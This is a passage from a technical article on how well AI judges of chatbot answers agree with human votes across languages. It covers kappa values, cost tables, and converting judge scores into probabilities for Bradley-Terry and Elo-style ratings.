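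A language can also fail because it has few votes. In English, with about 2,000 pairs, the intervals are about ±0.03 around κ. Their width shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so 200 pairs give about ±0.10 and 100 give about ±0.13. A judge with a true κ of 0.17, the best value in English, would pass about 94% of the time with 200 pairs but only about 70% with 100.

The check is also easy to pass, so it can rule out a useless judge but can't show that a judge is good. With 200 pairs, a κ of 0.11 is enough. If there were no ties and each answer won half the time, that would mean agreeing with people on 55.5% of pairs.

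A higher κ in one language doesn't prove that the judge works better in that language. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that voters in that language may read more carefully or ask easier questions. Comparing two judges on the same language avoids this problem. In most languages, Gemma 4 31B agreed with people more than Qwen3.5 27B did.

### What a κ below 0.2 means

The table shows results for some of the judges in English. The rank correlation compares each judge's ranking of 20 models with the human ranking, and the cost is for 1,000 verdicts.

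| Judge | κ (95% interval) | Rank correlation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 (0.14 to 0.20) | 0.72 | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 (0.13 to 0.20) | 0.73 | $0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18) | 0.69 | $4.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.16) | 0.78 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.14) | 0.75 | $0.36 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.48 | $0.74 |

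People did little better than these very poor values. When Lushtaku and colleagues judged 200 English and French pairs themselves, their κ with the original votes was 0.2. They write that the AI judges outperform this figure, although every judge they list for English is below it. With 200 pairs, the human figure could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.3, so the test doesn't show whether people or the best AI judges predict a vote more accurately.

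Votes on these sites are hard to predict because the voter wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted. In the Indian-language study described earlier, the native speakers all judged the same prepared prompts and agreed with each other at a κ of 0.54.

Ties explain much of the remaining disagreement. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* compared eight AI judges with Chatbot Arena votes and found κ values of 0.15 to 0.23. Judges and voters gave the same verdict (win, tie or loss) on only 44% to 49% of pairs. When both picked a winner, they agreed 72% to 78% of the time, with a κ of 0.44 to 0.55. Voters called a tie on about 40% of pairs, while the judges' tie rates ranged from 13% to 47%.

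#### From single verdicts to averages

A low κ means that a single verdict is a poor guide to what a particular person would prefer, but an average over many verdicts can still be accurate. The same eight judges ranked 55 models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98.

Suppose that people prefer model A to model B in 60% of pairs, and that a judge agrees with each vote 74% of the time and disagrees at random. A then scores 54.8%, by the formula for random errors given earlier. Over 900 pairs the standard error is about 1.7 points, so A's lead is clear. Over 100 pairs it is 5 points, and B could easily come out ahead.

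The rank correlations in JudgeArena's own test are lower, at 0.48 to 0.78, partly because its 20 models are closer in strength and it used far fewer comparisons. The correlations are also very uncertain (Gemma's 0.72 has an interval from 0.36 to 0.91), so the table can't show which judge ranks models best.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favour one model, and κ can't reveal them, so an evaluator has to check for them separately. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) offers another open tool, which measures judges' preferences for the first answer and for longer answers. The paper reports that judges are much less reliable in languages with less training text.

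### An earlier check in 18 languages

*Déjà Vu* had already compared four judges with Chatbot Arena votes in 2025, using 200 pairs in each of 18 languages. It used Krippendorff's α to measure agreement.

| Judge | Average α | Languages in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 6 |
| Command A | 0.26 | 6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.25 | 5 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.20 | 1 |

The α values are higher than JudgeArena's κ values, but the two measures treat ties differently. *Déjà Vu* used the version of α that squares the distance between verdicts, so if a tie lies halfway between a win and a loss, confusing a tie with a win counts a quarter as much as confusing a win with a loss. Ordinary κ counts both as full disagreements. The judges, models and votes also differed, so these figures don't show that judges have become worse.

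*Déjà Vu* concludes that the best judge depends on the language. That is plausible, since models perform differently across languages, but the counts are weak evidence for it. If the top three judges were equally good in every language, each would still come out best in five or six by chance. The results are more useful for ruling out Aya Expanse 32B than for choosing among the other three.

### Replacing wins and ties with probabilities

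JudgeArena's default instructions ask the judge for two scores from 0 to 10, one for each answer. It turns the difference between them into the probability that A is better:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give 50%, so a tie still earns half credit. A narrow win earns only slightly more than a tie, whereas under a hard verdict (a plain win, tie or loss) every win earns full credit.

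The table shows the credit for four differences. The last two columns apply it to the earlier example of five wins, three ties and two losses, assuming every win and loss is by the same margin.

| Difference in scores | Credit for the higher-scored answer | Score for the ten comparisons | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 57.4% | 52.2% | 16 |
| 2 | 64.6% | 54.4% | 30 |
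| 9 | 93.7% | 63.1% | 93 |
| Hard verdicts, ties at half credit | 100% | 65.0% | 108 |

When margins differ, scoring with probabilities instead of hard verdicts can change the winner. A model that wins six comparisons by one point and loses four by two points scores 60% with hard verdicts but 48.6% with probabilities. Probabilities are an improvement only if a two-point difference is stronger evidence than a one-point difference.

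The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models described earlier estimate how often ties occur. JudgeArena doesn't need this estimate because a tie is the midpoint of its scale. The evaluator chooses a multiplier, here 0.3, instead of a tie weight. A multiplier near zero makes every comparison almost a tie, and a very large one makes almost any win count as a full win. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* used human votes to estimate the multiplier for three judges that gave a single score from 0 to 10, and found values from 0.28 to 0.43. At 0.43, a two-point win would earn about 70% instead of the 65% it earns at 0.3.

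Probabilities also reduce the effect of position bias. In the same study, three judges scored the first answer about half a point higher on average and picked it 61% to 66% of the time. In JudgeArena's formula, a half-point advantage raises an even score from 50% to only 53.7%. Judging each pair in both orders is still safer, and JudgeArena offers this as an option.

JudgeArena seems to use the probabilities only for its Elo-style ratings, not for its benchmark win rates. The weakest model on m-ArenaHard v2.0 scored 0% in Polish, but if win rates used the probabilities, even a model that lost every comparison 10–0 would score 4.7%.

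### Ratings from many opponents

To avoid depending on one reference model, JudgeArena can rate a new model against many. The new model answers prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the judge compares each answer with one that another model gave to the same prompt. The tool then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for how strong each opponent was. The results between existing models come from human votes, so nobody has to vote on the new model's answers.

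A weak model will be compared with some models near its own level, which avoids the problem of a reference that is too strong. Lushtaku and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons per model, which would cost about 25 cents in judge calls at Gemma's price.

To test the accuracy of ratings based on AI verdicts, JudgeArena replaced the human votes on 2,000 comparisons among 20 models with AI verdicts. The resulting ratings differed from the human ones by 54 Elo points on average. A 54-point gap corresponds to winning 58% of comparisons, so an error of that size could make two equal models look clearly different. The ratings can separate strong models from weak ones, but not models of similar strength.

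Thakur, Kazi and colleagues (2024) also used many opponents in an earlier multilingual benchmark, *MIRAGE-BENCH*, which tested 19 models on answering questions from Wikipedia passages in 18 languages. GPT-4o compared every pair of models on a sample of the questions, which takes 171 comparisons and costs $5 to $10 per question. To reduce the cost, they trained a small statistical model to predict the Bradley-Terry strengths from cheaper measurements, such as whether the answer was in the right language and cited the right passages. Its rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.91 with those based on GPT-4o's verdicts, but this figure doesn't measure how well they agree with people's judgments.

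Thakur and colleagues had also tried rating each answer separately, but found that 16 of 18 models received about 4 out of 5.

### Do probabilities make ratings more accurate?

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* tested this with eight judges and about 25,000 comparisons per judge. It left out each of the 55 models in turn, set the multiplier using human votes on the others, and estimated the missing model's rating. The average error was 45.9 Elo points with hard verdicts and 17.9 with probabilities.

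Hard verdicts had spread the models too far apart, putting the weakest quarter 61 points too low on average and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. Purely random errors would instead have pulled the ratings together. The study's explanation is that a hard verdict counts a narrow win the same as a decisive one. Another likely reason is that thousands of voters have different tastes, while one judge applies the same preferences every time.

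Most of the improvement doesn't require the judge's scores. The study also tried giving every win a fixed credit of 0.75 and every loss 0.25, with ties at 0.5. This gave an average error of 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for probabilities in the same test. But the study chose 0.75 in hindsight as the best of five values, so an evaluator without human votes wouldn't have known to use it. A credit of 0.95 gave an error of 35.4 points.

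This fixed credit makes no difference to a ranking based on win rates against one reference. If S is the ordinary score with ties at half credit, the new score is

0.75 × wins + 0.5 × ties + 0.25 × losses = 0.25 + 0.5 × S

with wins, ties and losses as shares of all comparisons. Every score moves halfway towards 50%, and the order stays the same. In the main test, too, probabilities hardly changed the ranking of the models. They matter mainly to someone who wants to know how far apart two models are.

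### Hard verdicts in 13 languages

The same study calculated separate ratings for each of 13 languages. For nine of them, the table shows the average error in Elo points and the rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over the eight judges.

| Language | Prompts | Error, hard verdicts | Error, probabilities | Rank correlation, hard verdicts | Rank correlation, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
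| English | 13,423 | 87 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Russian | 2,737 | 130 | 28 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Chinese | 2,308 | 146 | 28 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Vietnamese | 793 | 274 | 60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| German | 773 | 145 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| French | 331 | 232 | 36 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Czech | 217 | 308 | 81 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Italian | 175 | 334 | 58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Persian | 158 | 355 | 91 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Hard verdicts did worst in languages with few comparisons. If each Persian prompt was used once, the 55 models averaged fewer than six comparisons each. A model that wins all of its comparisons has no finite Bradley-Terry strength, so its rating depends on the limit the evaluator sets on extreme values. With a credit of 0.75 per win, the same model would be rated about 191 points above its opponents.

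Part of the improvement comes from moving uncertain ratings towards the middle, which reduces large errors even when it adds no information. But the rankings also improved in most of the languages with few comparisons, so the size of the score differences seems to help there.

Vietnamese and German have almost the same number of prompts, but the error with hard verdicts is nearly twice as large in Vietnamese, so the number of prompts isn't the only cause. The judges may be worse at Vietnamese, or people voting in Vietnamese may have seen a different mix of models. The human ratings in this test also combine all languages, so a model that is weaker in Vietnamese than in other languages would add to the error even if the judge were perfect.

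With so little data, adjusting the method to each language can make it worse. When the study estimated a separate multiplier for Czech, the error rose from 81 to 103 points. The study recommends using one multiplier for all languages.

#### When the scores mean little

Probabilities depend on larger score differences being more reliable, which they were in the main Chatbot Arena data. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time at the smallest differences and 85% of the time at differences above four points.

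On French votes from ComparIA, this pattern almost disappeared for two Qwen judges. Replacing hard verdicts with probabilities lowered Qwen3.5 27B's rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.66 and Qwen3 32B's from 0.81 to 0.58. Qwen3 32B also changed its preferred answer in 46.8% of comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped.

Checking κ alone would probably have missed this. The two judges' κ values were 0.10 and 0.12, only a little below the 0.13 to 0.16 of the five other judges, whose rankings held steady or improved slightly. An evaluator who wants to use score differences in a new language should therefore also test whether the judge agrees with people more often when the difference is larger. The human votes collected for κ can be reused for this test, although 200 pairs would give only a rough answer.
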